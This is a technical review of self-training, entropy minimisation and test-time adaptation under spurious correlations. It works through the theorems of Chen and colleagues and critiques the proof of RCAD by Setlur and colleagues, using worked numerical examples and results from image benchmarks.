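Nothing in the loss singles out w₂. To see what happens to it, fix an example's signal features and write μ = w₁·x₁. The spurious part of the output, w₂·x₂, is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ² = w₂ᵀΣ₂w₂. The loss therefore depends on w₂ only through σ:

L(w) = E g_σ(w₁·x₁), where g_σ(μ) = E exp(−|μ + σz|) and z is a standard normal variable.

Since ∂σ/∂w₂ = Σ₂w₂/σ, the chain rule gives

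⟨∇_{w₂}L, w₂⟩ = (∂L/∂σ)·(w₂ᵀΣ₂w₂)/σ = σ·∂L/∂σ.

(Chen and colleagues print a different factor in this derivative, which doesn't affect the sign.) By the growth test, a small descent step shortens w₂ if the loss rises with σ and lengthens it if the loss falls with σ. Which of these happens depends on μ:

| Signal part μ | Loss at σ = 0 | Loss at σ = 0.5 | Loss at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.699 | 0.523 |
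| 1 | 0.368 | 0.408 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.153 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.081 |

At μ = 0, the output starts at the peak of the loss, so spurious noise can only lower the loss. A larger σ lowers the average loss further, so the spurious weight grows. At μ = 3, the loss is convex around the output. Moving the output to 2 raises the loss by 0.086, while moving it to 4 lowers it by only 0.031, so noise raises the average loss and the spurious weight shrinks. At σ = 1, the effect of increasing σ changes sign near μ = 1.3.

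The derivative also has a simple exact form. Let f(0) be the probability density of the output w·x at the decision boundary. Then

∂L/∂σ = σ·(L(w) − 2f(0)).

As the standard deviation σ of Gaussian noise increases, the average of a function changes at a rate of σ times the average of its second derivative. The second derivative of exp(−|t|) is exp(−|t|) itself, except at the kink at t = 0, which contributes −2f(0) to the average, where f(0) is the density at the decision boundary. The spurious weight therefore shrinks exactly when the average loss is more than 2f(0). Examples near the boundary enlarge the spurious weight, and moderately confident ones shrink it.

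For any σ, g_σ(μ) decreases as |μ| grows, so every small step lengthens the signal weight w₁. If the spurious weight w₂ shrinks at the same time, its share of the total weight falls.

### Two ways to make it grow

Chen and colleagues give two cases in which entropy minimisation increases reliance on the spurious feature. In one, the classifier puts no weight on the signal (w₁ = 0). Every example then has μ = 0, and the classifier can become more confident only by enlarging w₂.

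That classifier would be easy to spot because its accuracy on the target data is 50%. Their other example is more worrying because the classifier starts with a low loss. Suppose the signal part of the output is ±10, with the correct sign, for 95% of the examples and 0 for the other 5%, and that σ = 0.5. The classifier is 97.5% accurate and its average loss is only 0.035. But the density at the boundary is 0.040, and twice that exceeds the loss, so the spurious weight grows.

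The confident examples can't prevent this because their gradients are almost zero. At σ = 0.5, cancelling the effect of one example at μ = 0 takes about 6 examples at μ = 2, 16 at μ = 3, or 17,000 at μ = 10. Protection against the spurious feature comes from examples that the signal classifies correctly but with moderate confidence.

### The two theorems

Theorem 3.1 of Chen and colleagues excludes these failures by four assumptions:

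- The signal features are a mixture of clusters, each with a single peak and neither too wide nor too narrow. Formally, along every direction the log density of a cluster has a second derivative between −β and −α. This rules out isolated spikes like those at 0 and ±10, and guarantees some moderately confident examples.
- Some signal-only classifier has a loss of at most τκ, where τ is the proportion of examples in the smallest cluster and κ depends on α and β. This keeps the clusters away from the boundary.
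- The starting classifier also has a loss of at most τκ. Because of the factor τ, even a small cluster can't sit at the boundary without violating the condition.
- The starting classifier has ‖w₁‖ ≥ 1/2 and a small σ, which rules out a start that ignores the signal or lets the spurious part swamp it.

Under these assumptions and a mild smoothness condition, entropy minimisation with a small enough step size brings ‖w₂‖ below ε in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With finite data, this takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ unlabelled examples, so making the spurious weight ten times smaller could require 10,000 times as much data.

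For α = β = 1, the proof's definition makes κ about 10⁻¹², and the clusters would have to lie nearly 30 standard deviations from the boundary, farther than in any ordinary data set. The theorem shows that the mechanism can work, but not how good a classifier has to be in practice. It also doesn't bound the final accuracy, because removing w₂ doesn't ensure that w₁ points in the best direction.

Theorem 3.2 does guarantee the best accuracy for a single signal feature with mean yγ and Gaussian noise. If the starting classifier's error on the target data is low enough, w converges to the signal-only classifier, again in about log(1/ε) steps. When all the variances are 1 and w has length 1, this starting error can be at most about 0.6%.

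Even this condition is much stricter than necessary. With equal variances, every weight vector of length 1 gives outputs with the same spread within each class, so the loss depends only on γw₁ and falls as w₁ grows. Training therefore leads to the signal-only classifier from any start that is better than chance. The proof needs a stronger condition because it requires w₂ itself to shrink before renormalisation, rather than only to shrink relative to w₁.

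### How good the start has to be

A smaller example shows where the real threshold lies. Suppose the signal feature is yγ without noise, and the target data have one spurious feature with standard deviation 1. The weight vector has length 1, so its spurious share alone determines the classifier.

If γ is less than 1, the classifier that uses only the spurious feature is a local minimum of the loss. Close to that classifier, entropy minimisation rewards any change that spreads the outputs further from zero, and the spurious feature has the larger spread. The signal-only classifier is always a local minimum too, so the starting point determines which of the two training reaches:

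| Signal size γ | Loss, signal only | Loss, spurious only | Largest starting share that succeeds | Starting accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.52 | any below 1 | 50% |

With γ = 0.5, a starting classifier with 90% accuracy on the target data ends up at 50%. The useless classifier has a lower loss (0.52) than the one that makes no mistakes (0.61). A better search for the minimum would therefore make things worse, and a low final entropy is no evidence that self-training has worked.

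A very strong signal has a different drawback, which is that it slows training. Once the spurious share is small, it shrinks at a rate of about (1 + γ)e^(−γ) per unit of training time t. A tenfold reduction takes about 12 units when γ = 3 but about 4,600 when γ = 10, because hardly any example has a noticeable gradient at the larger γ. Larger steps can compensate for the slowdown.

### Experiments with digits and faces

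Chen and colleagues first checked the theory on Gaussian data with two signal features and two spurious ones. Entropy minimisation raised target accuracy from 95.9% to 97.5%, the best possible, and reduced both spurious weights from 0.33 to 0. A more common form of pseudo-labelling, which relabelled the data every 50 epochs and left out the least confident examples, gave nearly the same result.

They then trained neural networks on images, where signal and spurious features are not separate coordinates:

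| Task | Spurious feature in the source data | Target accuracy before | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in CelebA photographs | Hair colour, perfectly correlated | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits | Colour, set by the digit with probability 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Two groups of digits | Colour, partly correlated | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits | Colour, set by the digit with probability 0.97 | 72% | 67% |

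In the last row, self-training lowered accuracy on the target data instead of raising it, as predicted. Raising the probability from 0.95 to 0.97 left the network 98% accurate on source data, so a user could not have detected the problem from the source results. But the network relied on colour enough that its accuracy on the target data was only 72% even before self-training.

The CelebA test departs from the theory in two ways. First, hair colour was not strictly independent of the label in the unlabelled data. The source set contained about 3,000 pictures, all of blond men or non-blond women, while the 57,000 unlabelled pictures kept whatever correlation between hair colour and gender the original collection has. Second, Chen and colleagues kept the labelled source loss in the objective during self-training, which helps hold the classifier near its starting point. Most of the predictions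 that self-training corrected were for the expected kinds of picture, such as those of blond women and non-blond men.

The mechanism was tested on the two-group digit task by recolouring each test digit 1,000 times and recording how the network's output varied. The theory predicts that self-training will move each digit's average output further from zero without changing its sign, and reduce the variation caused by colour. This happened for 9,251 of 10,000 digits.

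### Labels from a separate model

In Chen and colleagues' method, the classifier labels the data itself and revises the labels as it improves. The result can differ when another model supplies fixed labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a strong pretrained student model that learns from the labels of a weaker teacher model. The minority group makes up a fraction η_ℓ of the teacher's labelled data and a fraction η_u of the unlabelled data on which the student trains.

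They analyse linear regression with noisy labels, where both models could represent the correct answer and the errors come from limited data. If teacher and student represent the group in unrelated ways, the error caused by the spurious correlation is proportional to (η_u − η_ℓ)² for the student and (η_t − η_ℓ)² for the teacher, where η_t is the minority fraction in the test data.

Suppose the teacher's data has 5% minority examples and the test data has 50%. The student inherits all of this part of the teacher's error if the unlabelled data is also balanced, and none of it if the unlabelled data is as skewed as the teacher's. This is because a fitted regression line is most accurate near the average of the data used to fit it, so the teacher's labels are most accurate on data with the same mix of groups as its own. The case for unbiased unlabelled data doesn't carry over to this setting,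 because the student can't revise the teacher's labels and doesn't start with a systematic preference for the shortcut that it needs to unlearn.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in image classification, where they trained only the last layer on top of pretrained networks. When the teacher was biased, the student's advantage over it shrank as they made the unlabelled data more balanced. They address this by retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with the teacher less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher is biased and the unlabelled data is balanced, part of the benefit seems to come from discarding minority examples, on which the teacher's labels are poor.

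### Entropy minimisation at test time

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive during use. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes entropy minimisation as the dominant objective for this, and it works well on some kinds of shift. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports that it gave the largest average benefit of three methods on small photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, especially the most severe ones. But these corruptions don't involve a spurious feature that points to the wrong class.

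Even on corrupted images, entropy alone doesn't determine accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one entropy-based method five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. They propose adapting several copies of the model at once, training the copies to differ from one another, and combining their predictions.

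A common safeguard is to adapt only on inputs whose predictions have low entropy, on the assumption that confident predictions are usually right. In a test on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that many of the selected inputs had wrong predictions.

When a feature is spurious, the safeguard can select the examples that the network is most likely to misclassify. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that, in the worst-performing group in Waterbirds, the quarter of examples with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy, because a clear, misleading background makes the network confidently wrong. Entropy-based adaptation reduced the model's accuracy on this group.

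The same paper works out when a single example does harm to a linear classifier. A descent step on an example adds a positive multiple of ŷx to the weights. If m₊ and m₋ are the average feature vectors of the two classes in the target data, the step changes the gap between the classes' average outputs by the same multiple of

ŷx·(m₊ − m₋).

The example is harmful if this product is negative. Under Chen and colleagues' assumptions, the spurious features have the same average in both classes, so they drop out of the product, leaving only the signal features. If the correlation is reversed in the target data, the spurious features contribute a negative term whenever they determine the prediction. Confident predictions based on the background are then the most harmful, so low entropy does not show that an example is safe to train on.

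The proposed method, DeYO, also checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. It destroys the shape, for example by shuffling patches of the image, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A large fall suggests that the prediction used the shape, and DeYO gives such examples priority in the updates. On Waterbirds it did better than the unadapted model, and on Colored MNIST it was the only method tested whose worst-group accuracy exceeded 50%. This works because the designers already know that shape is the signal. Plain entropy minimisation doesn't use that knowledge.

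### Improving the start first

Self-training can also succeed if it starts from a better classifier. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loss and renormalised update as Chen and colleagues, but starts from a classifier fitted to source data by ordinary training. In the source data, the signal separates the classes with a margin of γ, and d spurious features all equal the label. In the target data, these features become independent noise with standard deviation σ_sp.

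The source classifier weights the signal and spurious directions in the ratio γ to √d. Its target accuracy is Φ(γ²/(√d·σ_sp)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With γ = 0.5, d = 20 and σ_sp = 1, this accuracy is 52%, far below the 92% needed in the table above, and self-training ends near chance. Garg and colleagues prove that self-training fails like this when γ is small enough relative to σ_sp and reaches near-perfect accuracy when γ ≥ σ_sp. This agrees with the two-feature calculation, in which the spurious-only classifier stops being a local minimum at γ = σ_sp.

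Their remedy is contrastive pretraining, which uses unlabelled data to learn features that are similar for altered versions of the same input and dissimilar for different inputs. They prove that, when the target noise is large, this strengthens the signal direction relative to the spurious one. A classifier trained on the new features relies less on the spurious direction, and self-training can then remove most of the remaining reliance.

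Across eight image benchmarks with various kinds of shift, average target accuracy was 48.9% with ordinary training, 57.0% with self-training, 62.4% with contrastive pretraining and 67.6% with both. When labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy by less than one point. Garg and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features. Self-training substantially improved the accuracy of classifiers fitted with source labels but hardly changed that of classifiers fitted with target labels. It therefore helped mainly by improving how the classifier chose among features the network already had.

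### When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, argue that removing spurious features can make predictions worse, even when the signal features determine the target exactly. This challenges the assumption, used so far, that a smaller spurious weight is an improvement. They study noiseless linear regression with fewer training examples than features, where training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

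The simplest case has two signal features, the target y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and a spurious feature s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2, and it contains no information about z₂. Without s, the minimum-norm solution is 2z₁, which gives z₂ a weight of zero. With s, it is z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂, which gives z₂ a weight of α. The true weight is 2, so using s brings the weight closer to the true value whenever α is between 0 and 4.

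With more features, the same guess can be right in one direction and wrong in another. If y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, the same kind of training example gives the model with s a weight of 2 on z₂, which is correct, and −2 on z₃, which is further from the correct value than zero is. Removing s then raises the error for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and lowers it for one whose members differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang prove that removing s can raise or lower the error even if the data is balanced so that s is independent of y in both training and test data, depending on how the other features are distributed.

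The experiment used 1,000 labelled photographs from CelebA. The task was to predict whether a person wears lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wears earrings. The last column of the table shows a remedy called robust self-training. A model that uses the spurious feature labels 50,000 more photographs, and a model without that feature then trains on these and the original 1,000.

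| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the feature | Without it | Robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy by one point. It raised accuracy by 26 points in the smallest group and lowered it by 11 among people who wore both lipstick and earrings. The average alone would hide this trade-off, and whether it is a good one depends on what the classifier is for. Robust self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept the gains in the two groups that wore only lipstick or only earrings.

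The objection is strongest when labelled data is scarce and the spurious feature keeps its relation to the signal features after deployment. In an experiment with pairs of digits, the accuracy gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as Khani and Liang added training data. Removing the feature may also waste information if the correlation persists after deployment but changes in strength. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) instead uses unlabelled test data to estimate how often each label now occurs with each value of the spurious feature, and adjusts the predictions accordingly.

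In the target data of Chen and colleagues, the spurious features are independent of everything else, so they can't be used to make a useful guess about an unseen direction. Removing them can still affect groups unequally, because each prediction then depends on the signal alone. With σ = 0.5, removal raises accuracy from 69% to 100% on examples whose signal part favours the correct class by 0.25. It lowers accuracy from 31% to zero on examples whose signal part favours the wrong class by the same amount. In Chen and colleagues' two-group digit experiment, self-training corrected 349 of the 10,000 test predictions and turned 86 correct ones into errors.

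## Raising uncertainty along adversarial directions: the signal weight grows and the noise weights shrink

Self-training makes a classifier more confident, and examples near the decision boundary then enlarge the spurious weight. Setlur and colleagues instead push training examples towards the boundary or past it, and train the classifier to be uncertain there. Their method, RCAD (Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions), targets noise features, which correlate with the label only by chance in a finite sample. It needs no unlabelled data or group labels.

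The paper states a theorem that every step makes a linear classifier's signal weight grow and its noise weights shrink, but the proof has gaps, and the weights can move the opposite way even when the theorem's conditions hold. The method did have the claimed effect in the paper's small test. Whether it does depends mostly on how the step length compares with the typical margin.

### The objective

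For each training example, RCAD takes one gradient step on the input, in the direction that raises the loss:

x̃ = x − α∇ₓ log p_w(y | x).

Here p_w(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Training then maximises the average of

log p_w(y | x) + λH_w(x̃),

where H_w is the predictive entropy. The first term is ordinary training, and the second rewards uncertainty at the new point. In most of the image experiments α was 0.5 and λ was 0.02.

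Adversarial training also alters inputs to raise the loss, but its steps are about a tenth as long as RCAD's, and it keeps the original label. RCAD's steps are so long that the altered picture no longer resembles the original. No label is clearly right for such a picture, so RCAD trains the model toward equal probabilities for all classes.

Setlur and colleagues argue that adversarial directions consist largely of noise features, so a long step exaggerates those features and the entropy term then makes the model unlearn them. They cite earlier research on adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues, however, describe the same research as tracing adversarial examples to features that can predict the label but are brittle when the data changes. These features can help on data from the training source, so unlearning them isn't always an improvement.

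In a linear classifier, the adversarial step is −αyw/(1 + e^m), where m is the margin. The step is parallel to w for every input, so it changes each feature in proportion to its weight, whether the feature is signal or noise. Signal differs from noise in that it adds a similar amount to every example's margin, while the amount noise adds varies between examples. Lowering all the margins by a similar amount can therefore cancel the signal's contribution, but not the variation caused by the noise.

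### The linear version

The analysis uses data with one signal feature and d noise features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the signal x₁ is Gaussian with mean βy and variance σ₁², and the noise x₂ is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ₂. The best classifier of length 1 is therefore (1, 0, …, 0).

Setlur and colleagues simplify the objective in three ways:

- They replace the logistic loss by the margin loss max(0, γ − m), which is zero once an example's margin reaches the threshold γ.
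- They replace the entropy by exp(−|w·x̃|), the same stand-in that Chen and colleagues use.
- They turn the likelihood term into a constraint, which allows at most a fraction ρ/2 of the training examples to have a margin below γ.

A step along the gradient of the margin loss moves an example by −αyw if its margin is below γ and leaves it in place otherwise. Since w has length 1, a moved example's margin drops from m to m − α.

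Training starts from the result of ordinary training with the margin loss. It then raises

M(w) = average of exp(−|w·x̃|)

by gradient ascent, with renormalisation after each step.

### Why raising entropy can have the same effect as lowering it

Self-training lowers the average of exp(−|w·x|), and RCAD raises the average of exp(−|w·x̃|). Both can shrink the noise weights because the function has different shapes at the points where the two methods act.

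Scatter in the classifier's outputs raises the average entropy when the outputs are far from zero, where self-training works best, and lowers it when they are near zero, where entropy peaks and RCAD is meant to act. Self-training lowers the average entropy and RCAD raises it, so both reduce the scatter.

The growth test makes this exact. Suppose every example moves, and let f(0) be the probability density of the moved outputs at the decision boundary. Apart from a term that renormalisation cancels, the inner product of w₂ with the gradient of M is

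(w₂ᵀΣ₂w₂)·(M − 2f(0)).

Ascent shortens w₂ when the average loss M is less than twice the density at the boundary, f(0), while descent on unmoved examples shortens it when M is more than 2f(0).

For example, suppose the margins have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. On the unmoved examples, the average of exp(−|t|) is 0.153 and 2f(0) is only 0.0005, so self-training shrinks the noise weights. With α = 2.5, the moved margins have mean −0.5, M is 0.60 and 2f(0) is 0.97, so RCAD shrinks the noise weights too. But with α = 0.1, the moved margins have mean 1.9 and M is far above 2f(0), so raising the entropy enlarges the noise weights.

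The signal weight also depends on α. If every example moves, M is the average of exp(−|m − α|), which is highest when all margins equal α. RCAD therefore moves the mean margin toward α. If all features have the same variance, rotating w doesn't change the scatter of the margins, and the signal weight grows only while βw₁ < α. In that case, ascent leads to the signal-only classifier if α is at least β. If β = 2 and α = 1, ascent stops at w₁ = 0.5, with a spurious share of 0.87.

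In this form, RCAD resembles the methods that aim for equal margins, with α as the target. If the signal is exact, α = β, and there are more examples than features, no classifier except the signal-only one reaches the maximum M = 1.

### The steps of the proof

Setlur and colleagues' argument has five steps.

**Ordinary training learns part of the signal.** The margin on a new example is Gaussian with mean μ = βw₁ and variance σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂ᵀΣ₂w₂. A test error of at most ρ therefore requires μ ≥ z·σ, where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability ρ. For an error of 2.3%, z is 2. Lemma 5.2 uses this inequality to bound w₁ from below at the start of ascent. The low test error follows from a standard generalisation bound, given enough training examples and few margins below γ among them.

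**The objective has a closed form.** Let a = (μ − γ)/σ, and let T(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. If α ≥ γ, every moved example ends up on the wrong side of the boundary, so its contribution to M is e^(m − α). Averaging over the Gaussian margins gives

M(w) = e^(μ − α‖w‖² + σ²/2)·T(σ + a) + e^(−μ + σ²/2)·T(σ − a).

The first term comes from the moved examples and the second from the unmoved ones.

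Lemma 5.4 applies the growth test to this formula. Its two claims need checking: the gradient has a positive inner product with w₁, and its inner product with w₂ is at most −c‖w₂‖² for some c > 0.

If Lemma 5.4 holds, a small enough step multiplies the norm of the noise weights, ‖w₂‖, by a factor below 1 and increases the signal weight w₁. Renormalisation doesn't change the ratio between them, so the noise weights' share still falls. By Theorem 5.3, ‖w₂‖ falls to ε and w₁ rises to at least √(1 − ε²) in about log(1/ε) steps.

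The calculations so far use the gradient over the whole population, but training uses only n examples. Setlur and colleagues adapt a result of Chen and colleagues to show that, with enough data, inner products computed from the sample are close to those for the population. The sampling error has to be of order ε², because ⟨∇M, w₂⟩ is only of order ‖w₂‖² near the end of training. That accuracy requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ examples. Once ‖w₂‖ is about as small as ε, sampling error can cancel further progress, so the theorem guarantees only that ‖w₂‖ stays below ε.

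This sample size makes the theorem less useful for explaining chance correlations, because they are already tiny in so large a sample. For ε = 0.01, the theorem requires about 10⁸ examples, ignoring constants. With d = 8, unit noise variances and β = 0.5, the plain average of yx over that many examples has a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.0006. The first step of ordinary training from zero moves the weights in the direction of this average, so it already does better than the theorem guarantees.

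### The bound on the noise gradient

The proof first drops some negative terms from ⟨∇M, w₂⟩. With x = σ + a, and φ for the standard normal density, the terms from moved examples are then a positive factor times

T(x)·w₂ᵀ(Σ₂ − 2αI)w₂ + φ(x)·(a/σ²)·w₂ᵀΣ₂w₂.

The proof must show that this is negative. If α is large enough, the first product is negative and the second is positive.

Setlur and colleagues write the tail probability with the complementary error function, erfc(x/√2) = 2T(x), and use two bounds that Kschischang (2017) proves in *The Complementary Error Function*:

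2φ(x)/(x + √(x² + 4)) < T(x) < φ(x)/x.

The upper bound holds because a normal variable conditioned on exceeding x has a mean larger than x, and the lower bound holds because it has positive variance.

At this step the paper replaces T(x) with its upper bound. But T(x) multiplies a negative number, so the replacement lowers the value of the expression. Showing that this lower value is negative does not prove that the original is negative.

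The lower bound repairs this step. It makes the expression negative whenever

2α > v·[1 + (a/(2σ²))·(x + √(x² + 4))],

where v is the largest noise variance. If a is bounded above and σ is bounded away from zero, it is enough for α to exceed some constant times v. The theorem already has a condition of this form, but the constant must be larger than the printed argument suggests.

The repair doesn't complete the proof. The term −2αI comes from −α‖w‖² in the closed form. The gradient of −α‖w‖² is a multiple of −w, so it shrinks the signal and noise weights by the same proportion and, after renormalisation, changes only the effective step size. A larger α can therefore satisfy the condition on w₂ while making the condition on w₁ harder to meet.

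The repaired condition also conflicts with an assumption elsewhere in the proof that βw₁ ≥ Kα for a sufficiently large K. Suppose all features have variance σ², and take the theorem's unspecified constants to be 1, so that α is at least as large as both σ² and γ. The repaired condition then requires K < 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

### Whether the conditions can hold together

Theorem 5.3 requires, up to constant factors, that β be at least α, and that α be at least as large as both γ and the largest feature variance. It also requires γ + c₀v_min ≥ β for some constant c₀, where v_min is the smallest variance in any direction. The number of examples must be large enough to ensure βw₁ ≥ Kα at the start.

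These inequalities can hold together. For example, with unit variances we can take α = γ = 1, β = 5 and c₀ = 4. A classifier with w₁ = 0.9 then has K = 4.5. This is possible in principle, but the theorem's formula requires roughly 800 billion training examples with eight noise features and unspecified constants set to 1.

The trouble is the order in which the proof chooses its constants. Since β ≥ Kα and α ≥ γ, the condition on c₀ implies

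c₀v_min ≥ (K − 1)α.

If K increases, c₀ must therefore increase too. But the proof treats c₀ as fixed and then requires K to be large enough to outweigh constants that depend on c₀.

It does this in order to claim that moved examples dominate the gradient, with a contribution that grows like e^((K − 1)α). But that estimate leaves out how fast the tail probability shrinks. The exponential factor and the normal density multiply to exactly

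e^(μ − α + σ²/2)·φ(σ + a) = e^(γ − α)·φ(a).

This is at most φ(a), so it shrinks as K grows. In the example it is 0.0009, compared with 0.018 for the unmoved examples.

The argument for the signal weight has a similar problem. The paper reduces it to what it calls a critical condition, which requires

(μ − 2αw₁² + w₁²σ₁²)·T(x)

to be larger than

(μ + w₁²σ₁² − (μ − γ)w₁²σ₁²/σ²)·φ(x)/σ.

Replacing T(x) by its upper bound φ(x)/x shows that this condition fails whenever βw₁ ≥ γ. The proof assumes βw₁ ≥ Kα, and Kα > γ, so the condition never holds under the proof's assumption.

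### The conclusion itself can fail

The proof is flawed, and the weights can move in the wrong direction. For Gaussian margins, the derivative of M with respect to the mean μ is 1/σ² times the covariance between an example's margin and its contribution to M. The derivative's sign follows from comparing two examples with margins μ + u and μ − u, for any u > 0.

Suppose μ ≥ α ≥ γ. The example with the larger margin doesn't move and contributes e^(−μ − u). The other example contributes e^(−μ + u) if it doesn't move and e^(μ − u − α) if it does. Either amount is larger than e^(−μ − u), so M rises when the mean margin falls.

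If all features have the same variance, M depends only on the signal weight. Ascent then shrinks that weight and enlarges the spurious share at every step where βw₁ ≥ α. With unequal variances and moderate K, the effect on the scatter can outweigh this.

In the example with α = γ = 1, β = 5 and w₁ = 0.9, the inner product is −0.068 for the signal weight and +0.004 for the noise weights, the opposite of the signs in Lemma 5.4. Ascent on M alone would reduce w₁ to about 0.12 and accuracy from above 99.999% to about 72%. The constraint on the training margins would stop this decline earlier, but ascent would still make the classifier worse.

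This happens because only examples with a margin below γ move, and here they make up 0.02% of the data. In general, the constraint guarantees that few examples can move. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is 5% of the training examples. For the rest, RCAD raises the entropy at the original inputs. This is the reverse of self-training, and it enlarges the noise weights that self-training would shrink.

The theorem's conclusion can hold even if β is smaller than α. For example, with unit variances, γ = 1, α = 3 and β = 1.2, M increases with w₁ up to w₁ = 1, so ascent on the population reaches the signal-only classifier from any start that is better than chance. A generous reading of the theorem's condition, "β at least α up to a constant factor", could cover this case, but the proof requires βw₁ to be many times α, which is not true here.

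### The toy run

Setlur and colleagues tested the linear version on 20 training examples with eight noise features of variance 1. The signal had β = 0.5 and σ₁ = 0.1, and the threshold was γ = 2. They ran 100 steps of ordinary training with the margin loss, then 100 steps of ascent on M.

With α = 0.7, the signal weight rose steadily to about 1 while the noise weights fell steadily to about 0. Test accuracy reached 100%, compared with about 70% after ordinary training. Continuing ordinary training improved only the training accuracy. With α = 0.01, the classifier relied on noise more than it had before RCAD.

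The starting accuracy is about as expected. Nearly every margin is below 2, so nearly every example has the same influence under the margin loss, and the weights point roughly along the average of yx. For such a sample, the noise part of this average typically has length 0.63 and the signal part 0.5, which gives an accuracy of about 65%.

Setlur and colleagues present this run as a check of Theorem 5.3, but the theorem requires β ≥ α ≥ γ, and the run uses the reverse order, with β = 0.5, α = 0.7 and γ = 2. Because α is below γ, a moved example can stay on the correct side of the boundary, so the closed form for M doesn't apply. Even the signal-only classifier violates the constraint, since its margins are around 0.5 and the threshold is 2.

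These settings avoid the failure described above. Almost every example moves, and the step of 0.7 is longer than the signal's mean margin of 0.5. The population values of M show the difference between the two step sizes:

| Spurious share | M with α = 0.01 | M with α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a share of about 0.69. From there, ascent with α = 0.7 lowers the share to zero. With α = 0.01, ascent on the population objective would lower it only to about 0.3.

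The increase that Setlur and colleagues observed at α = 0.01 must therefore come from the small sample. Among eight noise features measured on 20 examples, some combination usually varies very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 instead of 1. A classifier that uses only this combination keeps every training output close to zero and has an M above 0.7, higher than any value in the table for α = 0.01. With α = 0.7, the same classifier has an M of only about 0.5, because its margins are far from the target. This is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' explanation that the moved point still contains much of the signal after a short step, and the entropy term then makes the classifier unlearn that signal.

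### Image benchmarks

The full method keeps the likelihood term, which counteracts the signal loss that ascent on M alone can cause. Setlur and colleagues tested it with an 18-layer residual network on six image benchmarks. The table shows average test accuracy over ten runs for five of the benchmarks. ME-ADA searches for altered inputs with high loss and high entropy, then trains on them with their original labels.

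| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 examples | 28.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 examples | 60.4% | 57.6% | 60.4% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-100, full | 76.4% | 73.2% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4% | 62.4% | 66.9% | 67.3% |

RCAD's gains are small but consistent. It also improved accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons where it was added to another technique, such as data augmentation or label smoothing. Label smoothing trains the network to leave some probability for the wrong classes. On 2,000 CIFAR-100 examples, label smoothing reached 29.2% accuracy alone and 32.2% with RCAD.

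RCAD helped more when the training set was smaller. With only 500 CIFAR-100 examples, it raised accuracy from 11.9% to 14.8%. We would expect this if RCAD removes chance correlations, which are stronger in small samples. But the benchmarks measure overall accuracy, not which features the network uses, and many other ways of limiting overfitting would also help most when data is scarce.

On the 2,000-example set, RCAD helped only when the step size was above about 0.5, which fits the linear analysis, where short steps are useless or harmful. The exact entropy term seems to matter less, since label smoothing on the same distant points did about as well as RCAD on some benchmarks, and sometimes slightly better. The benefit may therefore come from any training that lowers confidence far from the data.

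A larger network gained a similar amount on 2,000 examples, rising from 30.2% to 32.3%, but gained only 0.2 points on the full CIFAR-100. In a preliminary test on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, fine-tuning with RCAD reached 77.76%, compared with 77.45% for ordinary fine-tuning.

RCAD adds at most 30% to the training time, because each example needs an extra gradient and an extra pass through the network. ME-ADA adds 185%, since it takes several gradient steps for each altered input.

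Training for uncertainty on distant points also made the networks more robust to small attacks. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.0% with RCAD, 92.9% with adversarial training and 88.3% with ordinary training. Unlike adversarial training, RCAD didn't lower accuracy on unaltered images. On images with some kinds of added noise or blur, it beat ordinary training by about 25 percentage points, though ME-ADA did equally well.

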